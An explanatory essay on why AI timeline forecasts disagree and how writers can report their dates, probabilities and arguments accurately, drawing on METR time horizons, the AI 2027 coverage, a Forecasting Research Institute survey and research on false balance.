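An r of 4 is near the top of what the record supports. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, and they had reached 94% thirteen months later. For many of the forecasts in Epoch AI's survey, r was close to 1. The choice of m matters more than the choice of r, as the table shows. A forecaster who thinks tests track half of what is missing (m = 50%) would still expect to wait 12 years even if AI mastered every test tomorrow. The mathematics results and the growth in revenue are reasons to choose a higher m than seemed sensible in 2024, and so to move a date of 2050 earlier by at least several years, but they don't justify setting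 m at 100%.

The correction also applies only once. Todd had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Forecasters who already extrapolate from the fast recent trend have no reason to shorten their timelines again just because others underestimated progress.

Forecasters who correct an underestimate can end up overestimating. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. In February, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026). The figure reported in November, with a month of the year left, was about a working week, well above the January median but less than half the February guess.

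Company heads, by contrast, have tended to predict progress too early. In early 2025, Amodei's forecast of two to three years meant 2027 or 2028. Todd's rule for six-month predictions is that the wait will be one to three times as long as predicted. If the rule also held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, Amodei's forecast would imply a date between 2027 and 2034.

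## Why are clear summaries of this dispute valued?

In *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines* (December 2024), Kaj Sotala asked users of the forum LessWrong for the strongest case that AGI was at most five years away. Most researchers expected a longer wait. In a poll of 138 researchers at a 2024 workshop, 16.6% expected AGI within five years and 37% thought it would take 20 years or more. Sotala complained that people who expected AGI within five years often said that they had thought about it a lot but wouldn't explain, that people at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believed it, or that it felt right given recent progress. Sotala wanted arguments that started from what current models couldn't do and explained how anyone would overcome those limits.

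Some answers did this. One began with RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and gave models about a 50% chance of mastering it by the end of 2025. It then listed the gaps between those models and AI that could make research on algorithms five times as fast. The models would have to handle longer tasks, vaguer feedback and larger codebases, and become much cheaper or faster than people. The author thought all this could plausibly happen by the end of 2028. A commenter replied that the gaps are, by definition, the abilities nobody can measure well, so benchmark progress would overstate how fast they will close.

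Other answers used different milestones or much bolder assumptions. In one, ChatGPT already counted as AGI in 2022. Another gave a 20% chance of superintelligence between January and August 2026. Its author assumed that AI's abilities were then doubling in a year, and that each later doubling would take half as long as the one before. All the later doublings together would then take only one more year, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The author admitted having no support for a key assumption, that doubling AI's abilities doubles the speed of research. August has now passed without superintelligence, though an event with a 20% chance should fail to happen four times in five.

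Two of the people who answered kept part of their reasoning private. One explained that "convincing predictions are also blueprints for progress". So the lack of public arguments that bothered Sotala was partly deliberate.

### Research debt

A newcomer could spend days sorting through a discussion like this, and the next newcomer would have to do it again. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) compare this problem to the debt programmers build up when they write code quickly and leave the tidying for later. Research debt builds up when researchers publish ideas without making them easy to understand.

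An unclear summary wastes more time the more readers it has. If an explanation takes *a* hours to write and *b* hours to understand, the author and *N* readers together spend *a* + *bN* hours. With 1,000 readers, another 200 hours of writing would save time overall if it saved each reader more than 12 minutes.

Olah and Carter call the remedy distillation. They argue that distillation can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, because a good explanation often changes the idea itself. In 2017 they thought almost nobody was doing it, since it offered no career path and few reliable jobs.

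People in AI safety took up the idea of distillation. Raemon (2020), in *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a topic page on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that a research field has to discover new ideas and also help newcomers learn the existing ones. Lizka (2022), in *Distillation and research debt*, urges more people to read Olah and Carter's essay, and *The benefits of distillation in research* describes how clearer explanations might speed up AI safety research. These posts show that people in the field want more distillation, but a measured benefit would be stronger evidence of its value.

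Writing an argument down clearly also makes it easier to refute. In *AI Timelines*, a 2021 overview, Karnofsky describes how he and his colleagues at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy first took their case to AI researchers and economists, but couldn't state it precisely enough to give anyone a fair chance to refute it. They then produced technical reports on the main arguments and paid outside experts to review many of the reports.

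Governments have also supported this kind of work. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, they set up a series of reports to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence on AI. Over 100 experts contributed to the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Forecasts take up only one section, so this support shows a demand for summaries of AI evidence in general more than for summaries of timelines.

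### Who uses the summaries

Karnofsky based his overview on research that Open Philanthropy had commissioned to guide its grants. 80,000 Hours writes for people choosing careers. *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a report from the research group Convergence Analysis, weighs the arguments for and against transformative AI arriving within ten years to aid planning.

The best career choice can depend on when AGI arrives. Suppose a student can start work in AI safety now, or first spend five years on a doctorate that would make each later year of work twice as valuable. Suppose also that the work only counts until AGI arrives, in T years. Starting now is worth T, and the doctorate is worth 2 × (T − 5), or nothing if T is less than five. The two are equal when T is 10, so the student should start now if AGI is less than ten years away and take the doctorate if it is further off.

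The student doesn't know T, so the choice depends on the whole spread of probabilities. 80,000 Hours very roughly gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one in which transformative AI arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. The waits in this table are assumptions chosen to fit those scenarios:

| Scenario | Chance | Years until AGI | Value of starting now | Value of doctorate first |
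|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Medium | 30% | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Others, including long | 30% | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Weighted average | | | 11.1 | 13.8 |

The doctorate is worth more on average, although it is worth nothing in the most likely scenario. But 80,000 Hours says its probabilities can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. If the fast scenario had a 65% chance and the other two shared the rest equally, the options would each be worth about 8 on average.

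The answer also changes if work matters more when AGI comes early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the expected impact of a strategy in a given scenario its "leverage", and separates this from the scenario's probability. With the original probabilities, the student should start now only if a year of work in the fast scenario counts for more than 3.25 times as much as a year in the others. A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay gave three reasons why work might have more leverage under short timelines: fewer people are preparing for them, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less.

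Lawmakers face a similar choice about when to act. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Early rules may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. They add that policies written for rapid adoption may be premature, and those written for slow adoption may be too weak. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suggests that disagreements over how much AI policy is needed are still mostly disagreements about timelines.

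Summaries also help the public judge what AI companies say. The 80,000 Hours guide opens with forecasts from three company heads, then examines the evidence to see whether they are just hype. A reader of an earlier version, *The case for AGI by 2030*, called the opening weak and pointed out that we don't take tobacco executives' word on tobacco's safety.

### Four summaries compared

These four summaries were written for different readers. The fourth is Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, which the website Clearer Thinking published in October 2025.

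| Summary | Conclusion | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI: over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 | Missing abilities, slow adoption |
| 80,000 Hours, March 2025, updated October 2026 | AGI: more likely than not by 2035 | A full account of slow adoption |
| Hastings-Woodhouse, October 2025 | No conclusive evidence either way | Revenue, slow adoption, deliberate slowdowns |
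| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Four plausible scenarios for 2030 | Probabilities for the scenarios, a date for AGI |

Karnofsky's overview presents several methods of forecasting transformative AI side by side, including a survey of researchers, a comparison with the computing power of the brain, and an estimate based only on how long and how hard people have tried to build it. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* checked the overview's figures against three of the underlying sources and found them fair. But the reviewers wanted a more concrete definition of transformative AI and an explanation of how much weight each source received. Six of the nine linked pieces came from Open Philanthropy, as Karnofsky had disclosed. The overview also left out some of the uncertainty. It reported that the brain comparison gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2055, while Ajeya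 Cotra, who wrote the report on that comparison, considered medians from 2040 to 2090 plausible.

The overview's evidence is now out of date. AI researchers have since brought forward their median date for AI that can do every task by more than a decade, and there are now direct measurements of AI's abilities that didn't exist in 2021. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues that these newer trends rest on fewer disputable assumptions than the brain comparison did.

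80,000 Hours has kept its guide current, acknowledging that some of Todd's own forecasts were too slow and removing a study on AI and materials science after MIT said it had no confidence in the data. The guide argues mainly for short timelines, but it includes a strong opposing case, that AI may stay poor at long, ill-defined work. Most of the sceptical articles it recommends are from 2025 or earlier, so they predate the advances of 2026. Updates can also be incomplete. In its companion review of expert forecasts, 80,000 Hours updated the text to show that Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029, as of February 2026, but a table still has the January 2025 figure of 2027.

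Hastings-Woodhouse gives the two sides the most equal space, with five arguments for short timelines and four for long ones. Two of the objections to short timelines are that benchmarks measure only what is easy to measure, and that automated researchers might still need more computing power. Both are still central to the dispute, although the article's test scores are old. The article also dates the invention of calculus to the 1770s, a century late, an error a reviewer might have caught. Clearer Thinking disclosed that the article was part of a paid partnership. The article first appeared at BlueDot Impact and promotes a BlueDot course.

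Bengio and colleagues had the widest range of contributors, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect slow change, and Tom Davidson of Forethought, who studies how AI might speed up its own development. They describe futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, each with a historical parallel. In the first, AI resembles passenger aircraft, whose speeds rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off. They report little expert agreement on which path is most likely and give no probabilities. That avoids false precision, but the student choosing between a job and a doctorate could not use it to work out an answer.

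Even this report became dated within months. It cited experts who gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and AI passed that score in 2026. It also projected that, if the old trend continued, AI could do software tasks lasting several hours with 80% reliability by 2027. METR's measurements reached about three hours in May, three months after publication. The team already knew that yearly reports were too slow, and had announced the first of a series of shorter updates to the 2025 edition in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. A simpler precaution is to label old work clearly. When 80,000 Hours (2025) shared a June article on reasons to expect a longer path to AGI, it told readers that the text didn't reflect the previous five months of progress.

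### False confidence and settled opinions

A clear summary can make a guess look more certain than it is. This is a risk with a funder's rough estimate, which can affect which research gets money, and that research can then make the estimate look better supported. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* asks whether, before ChatGPT, anyone at Open Philanthropy whose median estimate for AI was less than 30 years away had power over substantial funding. The post asks for evidence and doesn't prove that dissenters lacked influence.

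Caveats also get lost as people repeat a finding. In a comment on Schubert's essay, Yarrow Bouchard contrasted METR's careful descriptions of its time-horizon graph with how others use it as evidence of rapid progress in AI generally. Bouchard also thought the essay's title claimed more than its contents supported. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* cites a warning that confident predictions of early AGI might do harm by leading developers who believe them to spend less on safety as they race to be first.

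Karnofsky replies to such worries that a little-known argument gets little criticism, and that any experts with a devastating objection are more likely to come forward once the argument is well known. The outside check of his overview gives this some support, since it found weaknesses that he could fix.

Better arguments may not change many minds, however. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated risks to humanity, and it offered money to those who persuaded others. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Rosenberg (2025) reports in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* that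 neither group moved much towards the other.

Both studies were about the chance of disaster rather than the date of AGI, and the second deliberately recruited people who strongly disagreed. A summary might have more influence on someone who has not yet formed a view, but neither study tested that.

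## How should a writer report dates and probabilities?

A summary with sound arguments can still mislead if it misstates what a single number means. A date may be a forecaster's most likely year or the median. A percentage may be a probability, a share of people or a success rate. Such mix-ups led newspapers to exaggerate how far a forecast had moved and a research institute to misreport its own survey. They also left many people mistakenly believing that METR's chart shows how long AI can work alone.

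### The doomsday that newspapers postponed

When Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, his median for AGI was 2027. By the time they published it in April 2025, his median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project. The title still matched the year the group considered most likely, but neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland thought AGI would probably arrive by then.

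The group published a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025. In the coverage that followed, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* said the group had revised its "doom timeline" and now predicted superintelligence in 2034. Sheridan's (2026) article in the business magazine Inc, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, opened by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The Independent dated the same scenario differently, with superintelligence later in 2027 and, in one possible outcome, the end of humanity around the start of the next decade.

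Anyone who compared 2034 with the year in the title would have thought the forecast had slipped by seven years. Comparing like with like gives much smaller changes. The table follows the group's convention of treating a bare year as the middle of that year when it gives a median:

| Forecast | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | about 1 year |
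| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |
| Superintelligence, as newspapers compared the dates | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The newspapers had compared the year the group previously called most likely with a central estimate from the new model. Several also mixed up two forecasters. The group's website used Lifland's assumptions by default, and these newspapers presented the results as Kokotajlo's view.

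The model produced the date on the website by setting every input to its median value, so the date wasn't quite a median either. This method can give a very different answer from the median of many simulated futures. Suppose a project has two stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, so adding the medians gives two years. But the chance that both stages take only one year is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the true median for the whole project is 11 years.

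Some of the coverage was accurate. The Independent described 2027 as the group's most likely year and quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030" along with his warning about the uncertainty. The group also accepted that it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It has since changed the website's default settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

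An accurate report in January could have read: "In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2028. He now says the end of 2030, but is highly uncertain." The word "doom" would be inaccurate here, because both dates are for a level of ability, not a disaster.

A forecast needs a date because it can soon change. On 2 April, AI Futures Project again revised its forecast, bringing its medians for AI that matches top experts forward by about a year and a half, mainly because coding agents had progressed faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo's median moved to roughly mid-2029. A January article that described the earlier forecast as what the group "now" expects would have been out of date within three months.

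### A percentage of what?

The Forecasting Research Institute's mistake was in the first report from its LEAP panel, published in November 2025. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it could write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

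However, survey respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. That share of votes is different from the scenario's probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has probability p. If it happens, the panellist expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, a smaller share b will choose it anyway. The institute scored answers by their squared error, so the best answer is the average expected share:

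p × a + (1 − p) × b

Two panellists with very different beliefs can therefore give the same answer:

| | Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing it if not (b) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Panellist B | 25% | 80% | 4% | 23% |

Panellist B thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as panellist A does, but a reader who saw only their answers couldn't tell them apart.

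The institute sensibly asked the question this way so that the forecasts could be scored. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. The institute could also have asked for each expert's own probability, even though nobody could score that answer objectively.

Calling the 28% a chance of the slow scenario was also a problem because panellists had to pick the closest of three descriptions and couldn't answer "none of these". A world with much less progress than the slow scenario would still match "slow" best. So even if the 28% were a true probability that "slow" will be the best match, it would include futures in which AI can't do what the scenario describes.

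Readers pointed out both problems, and the institute agreed. By early December it had changed the sentence to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to judge the rapid scenario the closest match. Some panellists may also have misread the question, which rewording the sentence couldn't fix. One superforecaster on the panel said he had. The error affected only one of 18 questions, and the institute said it didn't change the report's main findings.

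A journalist who relied on the institute's own summary would have repeated the mistake. The report did include the exact question, but about a hundred pages in, and with its scenarios the question ran to three and a half pages. It is worth finding the question as respondents saw it before putting any survey result in a headline.

### The hours on METR's chart

The hours on METR's chart measure how long a task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works, as METR explains in the first answer on its results page. A common misreading of the chart is that "AI can now work for 12 hours on its own."

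People also use the chart to support claims about things it doesn't measure. In April 2026 the Malaysian newspaper The Star reported, in *How do you measure an AI boom?*, that optimists cited the chart as a sign that AGI was close, while people worried about AI safety saw it as evidence of a coming apocalypse. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely AI is to take over. MIT Technology Review had already called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". In November the magazine blamed the misreadings on the complexity of METR's measures, according to Newsroom America.

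One of the chart's main creators, Thomas Kwa of METR, published a list of its limitations in January 2026. He warned that a 50% time horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI. Some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are damaging or hard to spot.

Whether delegating a task to AI saves time depends partly on how long the work takes to check. Suppose a person can do a task in t hours, AI succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person has to redo every failed task from scratch, delegating takes c + (1 − p)t hours on average, so it saves time only when c is less than p × t. For a four-hour task with a 50% chance of success, checking must take less than two hours.

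METR can't measure a 99% time horizon, which a writer might want to quote instead. Kwa estimates that measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect AI would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

The published figures also look more precise than they are. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a headline about one model beating another by 10% or 20%.

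An accurate sentence about that model would be: "METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person around five hours, though the true figure could be anywhere from two hours to twenty." If that is too long for a newspaper, cutting the range at the end is safer than cutting "about half the time" or "take a skilled person", because removing either of those phrases changes the claim.

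### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord argues in his Forethought essay that a single year is a poor way to communicate any AI timeline. Forecasters may intend it as a median, but he thinks most people treat it as a deadline and can complain if the event hasn't happened by then. He also thinks almost everyone would take "four years" to mean something like three to five. Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was about four years away, but his 80% interval ran from one year to more than 25 years.

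People who take a forecast date as a deadline will often conclude that a sound forecast has failed when the date passes. Kokotajlo estimated a 73% chance that 2028, his most likely year, would pass without the milestone. Even a well-judged median date should pass without the event half the time. Ord worries that if 2027 passes uneventfully, people who mentioned that year and their wider community could be discredited, because so many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

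Ord's alternative is "broad timelines", a probability distribution that gives serious weight to both early and late arrival. He gives two main reasons. First, well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must think most of the others have little chance of being right. Second, many of those people have wide ranges themselves. Ord points to a collection of leading estimates from 2023, compiled by Epoch AI, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years.

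Better evidence can justify a narrower range than expert disagreement now suggests, and Ord wrote the essay before METR's study of Anthropic appeared. Experts' forecasts also differ partly because they use different milestones, so a forecast for one well-defined milestone may not need as wide a range.

A very wide range can also sound uninformative. Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's forecast to a policymaker, who replies that the forecaster evidently has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary, and much better than "four years", but admits that it understates how informative the forecast is. He also expects some government ministers to use a wide range as an excuse to believe whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

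Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a median wait of about 12 years. A forecast that treated each of the next 100 years as equally likely would give it a 5% chance and a median wait of 50 years. The difference between 5% and 20% is large for someone planning the next five years, but Ord's range of "3 to 100 years" doesn't show it.

A writer can convey a forecast's wide uncertainty and still be informative by giving the chance that transformative AI arrives by each of several dates. Counting from early 2026, Ord's figures are about 10% by 2029, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2038 and 90% by 2126. A government deciding whether to fund a five-year research programme can use the 20% figure, while someone estimating whether a child born today will grow up before transformative AI arrives can use the 50% figure.

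### Probability words and public trust

Experiments on climate reports suggest that readers often misjudge the probability a writer means by a word such as "likely" when no figure accompanies it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a chance of at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought the panel's sentences conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the numerical range appeared next to the word, the answers moved closer to the official meanings.

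*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 participants in total, on whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust. One ran on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly. Most of that drop came from verbal statements that a figure was uncertain, rather than from numerical ranges.

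Neither team tested AI forecasts. The trust experiments used figures such as unemployment, where the range is narrow and the uncertainty is about something that has already happened. Their results are a reason to print "2027 to 2050" instead of "around 2030, but uncertain", though they don't show that readers would trust a forecaster whose range runs from 3 years to 100.

The form of a number can also matter. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When people were asked for a "1 in X" chance and given examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The survey measured what people believed, not how they understood a forecast, but the difference is a good reason not to convert survey answers into another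 format without saying how people were asked for them.

### A sentence with the whole forecast in it

Most of these errors are hard to make in a sentence that says who made the forecast, when, for which milestone, with what median and range, and on what conditions:

> In *month and year*, *forecaster* gave *milestone* a 50% chance of arriving by *median date* and an 80% chance of arriving between *early date* and *late date*, assuming *conditions*.

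A writer should describe the milestone in plain words, because "AGI" alone could mean several things. "By the end of 2028" is better than "by 2028", which could mean the start or the end of the year. If the forecaster set no conditions, the writer can leave out the last clause.

Ord's forecast fits the pattern: "In early 2026, Toby Ord estimated a 50% chance that, by 2038, there would be AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that was doubling the pace of science and technology. He gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between about 2029 and 2126."

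The pattern also works, with a small change, for forecasters who give the chance of arrival by a fixed date. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast under a headline announcing that the intelligence explosion looked like happening in 2027 after all. The headline has a year but no probability or condition, so a newspaper that copied it could repeat the mistakes of January in the opposite direction. "AGI in 2027" would be wrong too, because the group's range for AI that could do all white-collar work lay on both sides of 50%. A full report of the forecast takes two sentences:

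> On 10 November 2026, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors forecast that AI able to replace a team of the world's best AI researchers would more likely than not arrive by the end of 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive by the same date.

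## How can a writer choose and state the arguments fairly?

A summary can report every forecast correctly and still favour one side, by picking the other side's weakest arguments or leaving out its best replies. Five steps make this harder to do by accident:

1. Fix the milestone and the range of dates.
2. Choose the three or four cruxes, the points on which a change of mind would change the conclusion.
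3. State each side in words its holders would accept.
4. Give the best reply to each argument.
5. Say how strong the evidence is and what would change the picture.

### Choosing the question and the cruxes

The choice of milestone can decide which side looks right. Choosing a superhuman AI researcher favours short timelines, because AI is strongest at coding and companies are training it to do research, while choosing a transformed economy favours long ones, because adoption takes time. A fairer milestone is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people, since the two sides disagree about it most directly. Counting from December 2026, the question is then whether such AI will more likely than not arrive by the end of 2031, or probably won't arrive before the end of 2036.

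To find the cruxes, a writer can ask how far each disputed point moves the date. Rough calculations with the figures that forecasters use give very different answers:

| Disputed point | Change in assumption | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of METR's time horizons | The true horizon is half the estimate | About 4 months later |
| How much AI speeds up coding today | 1.2 times instead of 2 | 1 year later |
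| How fast time horizons grow | Doubling every 7 months instead of 3.6 | 20 months later |
| How much of what AI lacks shows up in tests | Half instead of all | 6 to 9 years later |
| Growth in AI companies' revenue | Slows with each doubling instead of continuing | 13 years later |

The rows refer to different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, METR's accuracy, which critics have examined in great detail, hardly affects the date. It matters far more whether tests track the abilities that AI still lacks.

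For the milestone chosen here, three questions cover most of the dispute: whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to other work, whether AI's help with its own development will keep growing, and whether the supply of chips and money can keep up. If the milestone were a transformed economy, a fourth question would be whether slow adoption would delay it.

Many arguments depend on the same evidence, so listing every one doesn't make a summary fairer. Two of the arguments Hastings-Woodhouse gives for short timelines are that AI keeps mastering benchmarks and that it can do longer tasks. Both would be weaker if test results carried over poorly to real work. A third is that experts keep shortening their timelines, but they are partly reacting to the same results. A reader might mistake these arguments for three separate pieces of evidence.

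### Stating a view you don't hold

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives four rules for criticising an opponent, which he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. According to LSE's *Rapoport's Rules for critically handling literature and reviewing articles* (2017), Rapoport never wrote them down, and Dennett reconstructed them from memory. As listed in EMCrit's *Anatol Rapoport's Rules*, the critic first restates the opponent's position so well that the opponent says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement, mentions anything learned from the opponent, and only then objects. Dennett, quoted in The Marginalian (2014), calls the rules the best antidote to caricature.

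Many defenders of long timelines could accept the summary "AI has improved very quickly at tasks with checkable answers, but most valuable work doesn't have them, and there is little evidence that the skill carries over." Writing that "sceptics think AI is just fancy autocomplete" caricatures their view. A fair summary of the case for short timelines is "AI's abilities have grown fast for years, AI is now speeding up its own development, and the trend has to last only a few more years." This is fairer than writing that "believers think a line on a graph will go up for ever".

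Dennett's rule of listing points of agreement helps readers see how narrow the dispute is. People on both sides accept that AI has become very good at coding and mathematics, and that by late 2026 it hadn't had a large effect on employment or economic growth.

Writers find it hard to judge their own restatement of a view they reject. On Econlib (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", named after the test in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. The liberal economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals understand conservatives better than conservatives understand liberals, would take the same test among libertarians.

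A newspaper could adapt the test by mixing its own paragraph on short timelines with five paragraphs by people who hold that view, then asking 30 others who hold it to identify the newspaper's. If the judges could only guess, about five would choose correctly. Ten or more would do so only about 2% of the time, so that result would suggest that the newspaper's paragraph had missed something.

The judges mustn't know who wrote each argument. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian who had tried to imitate liberal arguments reported that more readers thought the attempt had failed than succeeded, and blamed this partly on readers knowing in advance that a libertarian had written it.

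Most writers won't organise an experiment, but they can send each paragraph to someone who holds the view it describes and ask what is wrong with it. That person should have a say over how the summary states the view, but not over the reply to it, since supporters may prefer a version that leaves out the view's weakest point. One paragraph also won't satisfy everyone who expects long timelines. Erdil relies on Moravec's paradox, for example, while Narayanan rejects it, so a summary that uses the paradox should attribute that argument to Erdil.

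### Answering both sides

Research on persuasion suggests how an uneven summary could tilt its readers. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, brings together several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. Each experiment compared two versions of a message. A positive correlation means that the version with the feature listed was more persuasive:

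| Feature of the message | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers objections instead of ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Mentions objections without answering them, instead of ignoring them | 65 | −0.05 |
| Names its sources | 13 | 0.07 |
| Sets out its supporting arguments in full | 18 | 0.14 |

So naming an objection helps a case only if the writer also answers it. The effects are small. If half of readers agreed with a message on average, a correlation of 0.08 would mean 54% agreed with the version that answers objections and 46% with the version that ignores them. But a writer could easily give one side all the advantages in the table, with full arguments, named experts and answers to every objection, and the other side only bare claims, which could sway readers even if every sentence were true.

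These experiments measured persuasion, not fairness or understanding. *Using two-sided messages to combat misinformation* (2025) defines two-sided messages as ones that acknowledge both sides but argue for one, whereas a neutral summary argues for neither. Two-sided messages also don't always persuade better. In three experiments with supporters of homeopathy, *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) found that telling people about isolated favourable studies as well as the scientific consensus changed no more minds than giving the consensus alone. Replies belong in a summary of AI timelines because readers need them to judge the arguments.

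A good reply answers the argument the other side made. If a sceptic says that AI learns best when a computer can check its answers, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only a partial reply, because a computer can check a proof. OpenAI's report that its agents had doubled their success rate on some of the company's research tasks is a better reply, because those tasks came from real work.

A writer should also hold both sides to the same standard. LSE warns doctoral students that every criticism they make of earlier work sets a standard their own work must meet. Someone who rejects METR's trend because it extrapolates far beyond the data should notice that Erdil's revenue-based forecast does too.

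### When equal space misleads

Giving each side equal space can create false balance, making two views look equally supported when the evidence favours one. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) found this in four leading American newspapers' coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002. Of the 340 sampled articles that dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming, about 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural changes explained everything. Another 35% included both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists thought.

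Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that the problem was real, but objects that the study mixed up scientific findings with what governments should do about them. Summaries of AI timelines also need to keep the two separate. Even conclusive evidence that AGI was near wouldn't settle whether governments should pause its development.

Readers struggle to correct for false balance even when they have the true numbers. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed 393 Americans how a panel of economists had voted on one of four issues. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. When the economists nearly all agreed, participants who read the comments perceived less agreement than those who saw only the votes, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. The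 comments made little difference when the economists were split.

Koehler also asked people to guess the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion. We can calculate this by squaring each group's share and adding the results, which gives a simple measure of consensus:

| Question | Split of opinion | Chance that two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Are people causing global warming? | 97% yes, 3% other | 94% |
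| Is a carbon tax cheaper than fuel-economy rules? | 93% yes, 5% uncertain, 2% no | 87% |
| Does a higher minimum wage make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs? | 38% yes, 27% uncertain, 36% no | 35% |
| When will AGI arrive? (2024 workshop poll) | 17% within 5 years, 46% in 5 to 20, 37% later | 38% |

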